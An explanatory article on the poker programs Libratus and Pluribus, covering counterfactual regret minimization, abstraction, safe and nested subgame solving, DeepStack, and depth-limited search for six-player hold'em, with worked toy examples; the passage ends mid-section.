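# Libratus and Pluribus: superhuman poker AI and the value of search

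## Poker as a problem of hidden information, and how programs played before 2017

Libratus and Pluribus are poker programs that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). In 2017 Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and in 2019 Pluribus beat elite professionals at the six-player game. Both programs start with a rough strategy for the whole game, computed in advance, and then compute a finer strategy during play for the situation they face. Earlier poker programs did nearly all of their computing before play began, an approach that made a lot of progress before it reached its limits.

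### The game

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) sets out the rules. Each player receives two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up: three after the first round of betting (the flop), one after the second (the turn) and one after the third (the river). A last round of betting follows. When acting, a player can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the largest contribution so far, or raise. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, put money in the pot before anyone acts. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot. Otherwise the best five-card hand wins it.

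"No-limit" means a raise can be any size from a set minimum up to all of a player's chips, while limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet. "Heads-up" means two players. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game, so 10 mbb/game equals 1 big blind per 100 hands. A heads-up player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game.

In chess both sides see the whole board, but a poker player with two kings before the flop faces 1,225 possible opposing hands and cannot tell which one is real. Game theorists group all the situations that a player cannot tell apart into one *information set*. A strategy gives a probability for each legal action in every information set, and those probabilities must be the same for all situations in the set.

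### A game with one bet

A small betting game shows how hidden information affects good play. It is a simplified version of one that Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, takes from a book by Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen. The pot holds $100. Player A has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal chance, and only Player A knows which. A can bet $100 or check. If A checks, the players compare hands immediately. If A bets, Player B can call or fold.

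If A bets only the strong hands, B folds to every bet and A never earns more than the pot. If A bets everything, B calls every time, winning 200 (the pot plus A's bet) half the time and losing 100 the other half, for an average gain of 50 per call. The solution is for A to bet every strong hand and half of the weak ones, so a third of the bets are bluffs, and for B to call half the time.

To check this, take B's side first. Folding earns 0. Calling earns

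1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0,

so B has no reason to prefer either action. Now take A with a worthless hand. Checking earns 0. Bluffing earns

1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 100 = 0,

since B folds half the time and gives up the pot, and calls half the time and takes A's bet. With a strong hand A clearly should bet, because betting brings in 150 on average and checking only 100. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*.

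At this equilibrium, A collects 75 of the pot on average and B collects 25. If each put in 50 at the start, A gains an average of 25 per deal and B loses 25.

An equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game if the players swap seats after each deal. When one player uses an equilibrium strategy, the opponent by definition cannot do better than at equilibrium. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent also cannot make that player do worse than at equilibrium. One seat may have an advantage, as A's does here, but if the players swap seats after each deal, the two guaranteed minimums of +25 and −25 average out to zero. Brown and Sandholm (2019) attach the same condition to the guarantee. In a podcast interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown similarly described the aim of the poker work as an equilibrium that would hold up "even if the other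 players knew our policy".

This guarantee is only a minimum, though. An equilibrium player profits only from opponents' mistakes, and only from some of them. If B calls half the time, A gives up 50 by checking a strong hand but loses nothing by bluffing with every weak hand. To punish the extra bluffs, B would have to call more often, which A could then exploit.

*Exploitability* measures this danger as how much more a strategy loses to a worst-case opponent than an exact equilibrium strategy would. If B calls every bet, A can stop bluffing and win an average of 100 per deal, compared with 75 if B played the equilibrium strategy, so B's exploitability is 25. It is also 25 if B always folds, but only 5 if B calls 60% of the time.

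### Counterfactual regret minimization

Algebra settles the toy game in two lines. Real poker needs an iterative method, and the one that took over the field was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), from Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A CFR program plays both sides of the game against itself, starting at random. After each iteration it goes through every information set and computes how much better each action would have done than the mix of actions it actually used there, with everything else held fixed. It keeps a running total for each action *a* at each information set *I*:

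$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v(\sigma^t_{I\to a},I)-v(\sigma^t,I)\right]$$

This total is the cumulative counterfactual regret after *T* iterations. Here σᵗ is the strategy on iteration *t*, and the version with the arrow is the same strategy except that the player always picks *a* at *I*. The function *v* is the counterfactual value. It adds up the payoffs that can follow from *I*, weighting each by the chance that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to *I*, and then by the chance that play from there ends in that payoff. The player's own probability of getting to *I* stays out of it, hence "counterfactual". (Zinkevich and colleagues divide the sum by *T*, which makes no difference to the next step.)

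The next strategy comes from a rule known as regret matching. Each action gets a probability in proportion to its positive regret:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(I,b),0)}$$

If no action has positive regret, the program chooses uniformly at random. The strategy it finally delivers is an average over all iterations, in which each iteration counts according to π, the player's own probability of reaching *I* at that point:

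$$\bar\sigma^T(I,a)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^{t}(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^{t}(I)}$$

In the toy game, both players start at random, so A bets half of the strong hands and half of the weak ones. B therefore faces a bet from a strong hand with probability 1/4 and from a weak hand with the same probability. The counterfactual value of calling is 1/4 × 200 − 1/4 × 100 = 25, folding is worth 0, and B's current fifty-fifty mix is worth 12.5. The regrets are +12.5 for calling and −12.5 for folding, so B calls every time on the next iteration.

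That is an overreaction, which later iterations correct. Because B always calls, A has stopped bluffing by the third iteration. Calling now loses money, so B's total for folding climbs to 37.5, against 12.5 for calling, and B calls a quarter of the time on the fourth iteration. The current strategy keeps swinging like this, but the average strategy settles down.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that CFR approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so the program can treat each decision on its own. If both players' average regret falls below a small number ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The bound on average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound also grows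 in proportion to the number of information sets, which is very large in poker.

Plain CFR walks through the entire game tree on every iteration. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* introduced versions that look at only a sample of the tree each time and reweight the results so that the regrets are still correct on average. In the most useful version, the program draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random but still tries all of the player's own options. In the toy game's first iteration, B would face a bluff in a quarter of such samples, and calling would have a regret of +100. In another quarter, B would face a strong bet, and the regret would be −50. In the remaining half, A checks and nothing is added to B's regrets. The average is +12.5, as before. The proof allows for a constant factor more iterations, but each one takes far less time. On a version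 of the bidding game Goofspiel with about 98 million possible histories, the time per iteration fell from 110 seconds to 0.15.

### Making the game smaller

Even with sampling, no-limit hold'em was too large to solve. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted about 6.4 × 10^161 information sets in the two-player version that research programs played, with blinds of 50 and 100 and stacks of 20,000. Standard CFR would need about 10^138 yottabytes of memory to run on it (a yottabyte is 10^24 bytes). Merging hands that differ only in which suit is which loses nothing, but still leaves almost 3 × 10^160 information sets. Limit hold'em has 3.2 × 10^14, or 1.4 × 10^13 after the same merging.

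In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta announced a near-exact solution to heads-up limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account of it. The group ran CFR+, a variant of CFR that never lets a regret total drop below zero, for 68.5 days on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, below the 1 mbb/game threshold they set for calling the game "essentially solved". They chose that threshold because a perfect counter-strategy playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years could not show with 95% confidence that a strategy within it falls short of an exact solution.

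For no-limit, researchers had to solve a much smaller game and hope that the solution carried over. This method, called *abstraction*, simplifies both the cards and the bets. Card abstraction groups similar hands into buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. Working on limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten buckets per round by their chance of winning, with a bonus for hands that might still improve a lot. This cut the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10^14 to 57 million. Bet abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the pot and all-in. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a bet of $100 differs little from one of $101.

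But human opponents can bet $101, or any other amount. Programs usually rounded a bet that wasn't in the abstraction, partly at random, to a size that was. In Ganzfried's example, the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes available are a check and a quarter of the pot. The program treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet otherwise. From then on, it may be using the wrong pot size.

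### Bigger tables, and Claudico

In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm described the standard approach in 2015 as solving an abstracted game offline, then looking up the answers in a table during play. Under this approach, making a program stronger meant solving a bigger abstraction. Zinkevich and colleagues had argued this in 2007, and *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* also linked faster algorithms to larger abstract games and stronger programs. Research groups met at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which Brown later recalled in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* "turned into a competition of scaling models".

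There was decent evidence for the belief. When Bowling and colleagues replayed Alberta's old limit programs against Cepheus, the 2007 competition entry lost 27 mbb/game and the 2011 entry only 8. But the programs were much more exploitable than these results suggested. Against a worst-case opponent, the 2011 program could still lose 106 mbb/game, and the 2009 one, which lost just 19 to Cepheus, could lose 441. Matches between programs hardly showed these weaknesses, because the other programs weren't built to exploit them. In no-limit, the weaknesses were very large. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a test in which an opponent built to probe for weaknesses took as much as 4,675 mbb/game from Hyperborean, a strong no-limit program of 2014. That is over six times what Hyperborean would have lost by folding every hand.

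Professionals look for weaknesses in a program's strategy, and in 2015 the CMU program Claudico faced four of the world's best heads-up no-limit players, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. They played 80,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino from April 24 to May 8. Claudico was an improved version of the program that had won the 2014 competition. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, put the computing behind it at over a million core hours, and its strategy filled about two terabytes. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt each hand twice, in separate rooms, with the cards reversed.

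The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), CMU's own report, called this a statistical tie. Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Brown and Sandholm, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. His reading seems fairer, since three of the four professionals finished ahead and the margin was not so far below the 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands by which Kim had beaten another specialist in a challenge match.

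In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four before the flop after putting in about half its stack, although the odds plainly favored a call. The rounding rule had shrunk the opponent's raise, so Claudico used the table's answer for a pot to which it had contributed 7,000 chips, when it had actually contributed close to 10,000. Polk regarded errors of this type as the program's biggest weakness, and a human who spots them can cause them on purpose by betting odd amounts. Ganzfried doubted that a better choice of bet sizes would fix the problem, since any abstraction small enough to solve leaves gaps between sizes.

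Claudico relied only on its precomputed table for the first three betting rounds, but on the river it solved the rest of the hand afresh while the opponent waited, using the actual pot size. The method had no general guarantee, because it assumed that both players had followed the precomputed strategy until then, and it still grouped together weak hands that differ in value as bluffs. Even so, Polk told Ganzfried afterwards that he thought river play was the strongest part of the program.

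## Libratus, 2017: solving the rest of the hand during play

In January 2017 Brown and Sandholm returned to a Pittsburgh casino with a new program, Libratus. It started solving the rest of the hand during play on the turn, one betting round earlier than Claudico, which had done this only on the river. Libratus then solved the rest of the hand again every time the opponent bet. It also partly addressed Claudico's biggest theoretical problem, the assumption that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy before the solving began.

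Brown and Sandholm divide the program into three modules. The first computes a *blueprint*, a strategy for an entire abstracted game, before play. The second solves the *subgame* the players have reached, which includes everything that can still happen after the bets and board cards so far, for every private hand the players might hold. The third runs in the background, mostly overnight, and fills gaps in the blueprint.

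### The blueprint

The blueprint is more detailed early in the hand than later. Before the flop and on the flop, it treats every hand separately. On the turn it sorts 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and on the river it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a short paper that accompanied a demonstration of the program, that this grouping and a limited menu of bet sizes shrink the game from 10^161 decision points to 10^12.

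The algorithm was the sampled form of CFR, except that about halfway through the run it began to skip most visits to actions with very negative regret, since these were almost certainly bad. This made it about three times faster, which allowed a larger abstraction.

Libratus used the coarse part of the blueprint, which covered the turn and river, only to estimate how much each hand was worth. It then computed a new strategy from those estimates and played that instead.

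### Why a subgame cannot be solved alone

Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't analyze a position without knowing how play reached it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show why in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, using a game they call Coin Toss.

Player 1 (P1) sees how a fair coin lands, but Player 2 (P2) does not. P1 can then either sell the coin or play. If P1 sells, P1 gains $0.50 for heads and loses $0.50 for tails. If P1 plays, P2 guesses the side, and P1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

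Say P2 guesses heads with probability *q*. For P1, playing is then worth

heads: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

tails: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

At q = 1/4 these equal the selling prices, +0.50 and −0.50, so P1 gains nothing by playing either coin instead of selling it, and averages 0. P2 can't push that average lower, because P1 can always get 0 by selling every coin. If P2 guesses heads more often, P1 does better by selling the heads coins and playing the tails coins, and if P2 guesses heads less often, P1 does better by playing the heads coins.

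If we swap the prices, so that tails sells for +0.50 and heads for −0.50, P2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing game itself is the same, but the right strategy has changed, and P2 can't work it out without knowing what P1 gave up by choosing to play.

Solving a subgame on the assumption that P1 followed the blueprint can give P2 a worse strategy than the blueprint did. Brown and Sandholm call this shortcut *unsafe* subgame solving, and it is essentially what Claudico did on the river. Suppose that in the blueprint P1 plays three quarters of the heads coins and half of the tails coins. A coin in play is then heads 60% of the time, so P2 guesses heads every time. P1 can respond by selling every heads coin for 0.50 and playing every tails coin for 1, an average of 0.75. In Brown and Sandholm's example, P2's blueprint was deliberately poor (it sometimes forfeited for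 no reason), but it would have held P1 to 0.50.

### Paying the opponent to stay out

*Safe* subgame solving adds a choice at the start of the subgame. P1 receives a coin that is equally likely to be heads or tails, then either enters the guessing game or takes a fixed alternative payoff. If those payoffs equal the selling prices, +0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails, the only solution for P2 is to guess heads a quarter of the time.

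Libratus did the same with poker hands. For each hand the opponent might hold, the solver let the opponent choose between taking the alternative payoff and playing the new, more detailed subgame, and it ran CFR+ on this enlarged game. If a strategy gives up too much against any one hand, the opponent can exploit it by entering the subgame with that hand, so the solver has to defend against all of them.

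Poker does not specify the opponent's alternative payoffs the way Coin Toss specifies selling prices. Earlier safe methods used an upper bound, the most the opponent could win with each hand against the blueprint. This guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but it misses a lot of possible improvement. In Coin Toss, P1 could get 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails by playing against the poor blueprint. With those numbers as the alternative payoffs, the blueprint and its pointless forfeits are still an acceptable solution.

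Libratus instead used an estimate of what each hand would earn if Libratus played the subgame as well as possible. Brown and Sandholm prove that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available by changing play only in the subgames.

Suppose P2 wrongly estimates the value of heads at +0.70 and tails at −0.70, so the error Δ is 0.20. P2 then guesses heads 15% of the time. P1 can play the heads coins for 0.70 and sell the tails coins at −0.50, for an average of 0.10, below the theorem's upper bound of 0.40.

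The method therefore depends on whether a coarse blueprint can give good values, and there is some evidence that it can. In a two-round version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy for one of the seats by 112 mbb/game. But the value of the game to the second player, calculated from the abstraction, was 35 mbb/game, close to the true value of about 37. This is an average over all hands, however, and the theorem requires every estimate to be close.

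The guarantee was also incomplete from the start, because Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, on first reaching the turn, and safe solving after that. It used unsafe solving there because the method often works well and needs less precomputed information.

### Hands that should have folded, and bets of $101

A player dealt a seven and a two of different suits should fold before the flop. An opponent who still holds them on the turn has already made a mistake. Earlier safe methods wasted effort on ensuring that this hand gained nothing from the new strategy. Libratus raised the alternative payoff for such a hand by the amount lost through the earlier mistake. This allowed the hand to do a little better in the subgame, as long as playing it that far was still a mistake, and let the solver focus on hands the opponent might really have.

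The allowance must be shared among all the subgames that the same mistake can lead to. Suppose that P1 earns 0.50 less by playing a heads coin than by selling it, and that two equally likely guessing games can follow. P2 can safely give the heads coin an extra 1 in one of them, or an extra 0.50 in both. An extra 1 in both would make playing the heads coin better than selling it.

Libratus used the same device to handle bets that weren't in the abstraction. When an opponent made one, Libratus added that exact bet to the game and solved what followed. The alternative payoff for each hand was the best result the opponent could have had from a bet in the abstraction, so the opponent should gain little from an unusual size. Libratus repeated this after each later bet, which is why the method is called *nested* subgame solving. On the turn and river, this removed the kind of error that had left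 Claudico with the wrong pot size.

When Libratus first solved a subgame in a hand, it also shifted all of its own bet sizes up or down by a random percentage of up to 8%, so its opponents kept facing sizes they hadn't seen before.

### Overnight repairs and human data

In the first two rounds, Libratus normally followed the blueprint and rounded the opponent's bets to sizes on its menu, as older programs did. The sizes were close together in these rounds, so the errors were small, but professionals could still look for them. Each day the third module, the self-improver, picked first-round bet sizes that the opponents used often and that were far from any on the menu. It had enough computing power to work out responses to about three of these a night. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, said in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) that any weakness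 the players found was gone by the next day.

This seems to conflict with Brown and Sandholm's statement that the techniques in Libratus "do not use expert domain knowledge or human data". They could reply that the humans' bets determined only where Libratus computed, and that its responses came from the same equilibrium-finding methods as the rest of the strategy and would work against anyone. That is mostly right, since Libratus neither imitated human play nor modeled its opponents' habits to exploit them.

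In one partial exception, the self-improver computed a response to some of the new bet sizes as if the opponent would use only that size. Brown and Sandholm concede that one could see this as exploitative. Libratus used those responses only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

Brown and Sandholm write that they took most of the bet sizes in the original menu from the play of earlier top programs, and that an optimization algorithm chose some of the early ones. Sandholm gave a slightly different account in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, saying the menu was "largely based on how humans and other AIs" had played. The claim holds for how Libratus computed its strategy, but it is too strong for the whole system that played the match, since human bets helped decide which situations got a precise answer.

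### Tests before the match

Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a strategy for full no-limit hold'em, so Brown and Sandholm built smaller games with two or three betting rounds. In each, they solved a coarse abstraction, then solved the last round again in full detail. The table gives exploitability in mbb/game. The third row shows the older safe method, which has a strict guarantee. Its figures come from the published version of their paper on safe solving. The last row shows the method that uses value estimates, treats them as uncertain, and includes the allowance for earlier mistakes.

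| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Older safe solving | 54.1 | 23.1 | 252 |
| Newer safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in the small game but very badly in the large one, where it failed with the best of three blueprints. With the other two, which were much coarser, it had cut exploitability from 284 to 66 and from 165 to 38, so a bad blueprint doesn't explain the failure. A designer who can't measure exploitability in the real game would have no warning of the failure.

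The newer safe method cut exploitability by a factor of at least four in every game. Judging by the gap between the last two rows, much of that reduction came from giving up the strict guarantee, particularly in the three-round game.

A second experiment tested unexpected bet sizes. Players could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but one player's abstraction left out the three-quarter bet. When that player rounded the missing bet to a neighboring size, exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game. Nested unsafe solving reduced it to 148, and nested safe solving to 119. Most of the improvement came from solving instead of rounding, and the safety constraints added a little more.

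Brown and Sandholm then tested Libratus in the full game against Baby Tartanian8, their program that had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with rarely chosen actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
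| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 |

Without search, Libratus was roughly level with the previous champion. Search added 71 mbb/game over the plain blueprint, or 45 over the tidied-up version in the second row. The uncertainty on each difference is more than 30 mbb/game, but both are large by the standards of the field. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs by only 12 and 24 mbb/game.

The last two rows are almost the same, even though the figure dropped from 1,465 to 119 in the small-game test. That test assumed a worst-case opponent, who would deliberately exploit the missing bet size. Baby Tartanian8 did not search for such gaps, as professionals would.

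### The match

From January 11 to 30, 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em: Chou, Daniel McAulay, and two veterans of the Claudico match, Dong Kim and Jason Les. As in 2015, the organizers dealt each set of cards twice with the seats reversed. Betting sites made Libratus a 4-to-1 or 5-to-1 underdog (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*).

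The players competed for $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each had done against Libratus than the worst of the four. This gave each player a reason to keep trying even when the team was hopelessly behind. They still cooperated, comparing notes on the program's weaknesses every day.

Libratus won by a total of 1,766,250 chips, which is 147 mbb/game or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and finished ahead of each player individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a result this lopsided would be very unlikely between equal players. That calculation treats the hands as independent, which isn't quite true because both sides adapted during the match, but this hardly matters with such a large margin.

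Libratus won at a higher rate later in the match, which fits Chou's suggestion that the overnight repairs were important, but luck alone could easily explain the change. Spice and Allen put its lead at 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands, or about 93 mbb/game, and it won the remaining hands at about 185 mbb/game. A p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of around 40 mbb/game for the whole match, and about twice that for the difference between the two parts. The change could also have come from the human players getting tired or discouraged. McAulay told CNN (2017) that halfway through "we thought we were going to win". Brown and Sandholm report no test of Libratus with the self-improver switched off.

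As the match went on, the human players made more aggressive moves early in the hand, according to Sandholm in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. He thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus computed its strategy live.

All of this took a supercomputer. Libratus used about 25 million core hours in total on Bridges, at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center:

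| Use | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Blueprint | 6 million |
| Nested subgame solving | 3 million |
| Self-improver | 3 million |

If the match used all 3 million core hours for subgame solving, that averaged 25 core hours per hand. Each game in progress had its own 50 nodes on the machine and used 14 processor cores on each.

### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes another program that searched during play and that beat professionals before Libratus did. It was developed at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, and played its matches in November and December 2016. Both teams say they developed their methods independently.

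DeepStack solved the situation afresh each time it had to act, without a blueprint, and then discarded the strategy. Between decisions it kept only two lists. The first recorded how likely it was to hold each possible hand, given its own play so far. The second recorded a limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand, and served the same purpose as Libratus's alternative payoffs.

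Solving to the end of the hand from the first bet would have been far too slow, so DeepStack looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of every hand beyond that point. The team trained the network on 10 million random solved situations from the turn and a million from the flop. Each decision took under five seconds on a single graphics card. Because DeepStack searched in all four stages of the hand, it never had to round an opponent's bet to a preset size.

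There is a theorem here as well. If the network's error is below ε and the solver runs for *T* iterations, exploitability is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where the two constants depend on the game. To play at normal speed, however, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes for each player, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won 492 mbb/game, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of the eleven by a statistically significant margin.

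Those figures are much higher than Libratus's 147, but the opponents were weaker, so Libratus has the better claim to have beaten the best humans. Brown and Sandholm rightly object that these opponents did not specialize in heads-up play, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating earlier top programs. The financial incentives were also weak, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three and nothing for anyone else.

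DeepStack has better evidence than Libratus on exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues tested it against the same kind of probing opponent that had exposed Hyperborean's weaknesses. This opponent uses the program's probabilities for every action to pick the reply that would be best if no more betting followed. It lost more than 350 mbb/game to DeepStack. The test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a cleverer opponent might still find weaknesses. But Brown and Sandholm's exploitability figures for their own methods all come from the smaller games.

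The two programs also differed in when they could use search during a hand. Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the first half of the game, according to *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games*, a later paper from the same line of work.

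## Pluribus, 2019: six players and a limited look ahead

Libratus could solve to the end of the hand because it faced only one opponent. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, plays at a table of six. Each extra player makes a subgame exponentially larger, so Pluribus needed a way to stop searching partway through a hand. It also lacked the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy provides in the two-player game.

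### Equilibrium with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from equilibrium cannot hurt an equilibrium player. With three players, one opponent's mistake can lose money for both that opponent and the equilibrium player, and the third player collects it.

If players each compute an equilibrium independently, their strategies also may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose three players choose hours on a clock face. One computes the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8 and goes to 12, another computes 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 5, and the third computes 2, 6 and 10 and goes to 6. Each has followed an equilibrium, but two of them are only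 one hour apart. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Even finding an equilibrium is hard. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for two-player games that aren't zero-sum, and zero-sum games with three players are at least as hard. No one has proved that CFR converges to an equilibrium in such games, though it still has some weaker guarantees. For example, it eventually discards any action that is always worse than some alternative.

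Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal. They set out to build a program that consistently beat human players, including elite professionals, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from its matches. The two-player theory may still help somewhat, because good players fold most hands early, and once only two players remain, the rest of the hand is a two-player contest for the pot.

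### A cheap blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint with the sampled form of CFR. This blueprint is much coarser than that of Libratus. It treats every hand separately before the flop, but in each later round it sorts all hands into just 200 groups, where Libratus used millions. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), a group on the flop covers 6,434 different situations on average.

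Brown and Sandholm also changed how much the early iterations count. The first iterations of CFR are close to random, and their regrets stay in the running totals for a long time. *Linear CFR* multiplies the regrets from iteration *t* by *t*. After 100 iterations, the first one makes up 1/(1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1/5,050 of the total weight, instead of 1/100. Pluribus used this weighting only for the first 400 minutes, because the benefit after that didn't justify the extra arithmetic. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the weighting made the program converge about three times faster.

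Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server. That is 12,400 core hours, or about $144 at the cloud prices of the time, compared with 6 million core hours for Libratus's blueprint. A finer blueprint would have played better, but it would have needed more memory or slowed down the search during play.

Pluribus normally follows the blueprint in the first betting round and always searches from the flop onward. It also searches in the first round if an opponent's raise differs by more than $100 from every raise size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain in the hand.

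### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of each position it reaches, assuming both sides play well from there. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show what goes wrong when information is hidden. In their example, Player 1 secretly chooses first, and then Player 2 chooses.

At equilibrium Player 2 picks each action a third of the time, so Player 1's expected value is 0 whichever action it picks. If Player 1 searches one move deep using these values, all three actions look equally good, and it has no reason not to play Rock every time. But the values are correct only if Player 2 doesn't react, and Player 2 can respond to constant Rock by switching to Paper and winning every time.

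*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* uses a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose Scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. All three actions still have a value of 0, so a search that uses only those values cannot find the right percentages.

The remedy is to let Player 2 choose a strategy for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. Here there are three simple ones: always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors. If Player 1 plays the three actions with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, Player 1 earns

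against Rock: p − 2s

against Paper: 2s − r

against Scissors: 2r − 2p

Player 2 will pick whichever is worst for Player 1. To be sure of not losing, Player 1 has to keep all three at 0 or above, which means p ≥ 2s ≥ r ≥ p. So r = p = 2s, which makes r and p 40% each and s 20%.

Player 2 has to make the same choice whatever Player 1 did, because Player 2 can't see Player 1's action. If the search let Player 2 choose differently for each action, Player 2 would answer Rock with Paper and Paper with Scissors, and every action would look like a loss for Player 1.

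### Four ways to finish the hand

Pluribus considers only four ways in which an opponent might play the rest of a hand, because nobody could list every possible way. One is the blueprint. For each of the other three, the program multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by 5 at every decision, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version biased toward folding folds 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%.

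When the search reaches its depth limit, each player still in the hand chooses one of these four continuations, or a random mix of them, without knowing what the others have chosen. The solver treats this choice as another action and uses CFR to solve for it together with the rest of the subgame. A strategy too one-sided does badly because an opponent can choose the continuation that exploits it.

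A player chooses among the four options separately at every information set where the search stops, so the number of combinations is enormous. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* gives the example of ten options at each of 100 such points, or 10^100 strategies. It also proves that, in two-player zero-sum games, a solution found this way is part of an equilibrium if the opponent has enough options and the values of those options are exact. The proof doesn't cover Pluribus, which meets neither condition and plays against five opponents.

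Modicum, an earlier two-player program, let only the opponent choose how to play after the depth limit, while the searching player had to follow the blueprint. That gave the opponent too much power and made Modicum play too defensively, so Pluribus lets the searching player choose too.

On the flop, if more than two players were in the hand at the start of the round, Pluribus searches as far as the turn card or the second raise, whichever comes first. On the turn and river, it solves to the end of the hand, as Libratus did. In Brown and Sandholm's judgment, the depth limit cut the computing and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. They also think that useful search on the flop with more than three players would probably have been infeasible without it.

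During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors with 28 cores in total and used less than 128 GB of memory. Each search took 1 to 33 seconds. In games against itself, it averaged 20 seconds a hand, about twice as fast as professionals usually play.

### Planning for every hand

As in the one-bet game, how Pluribus should play one hand depends on how it would have played all the others.

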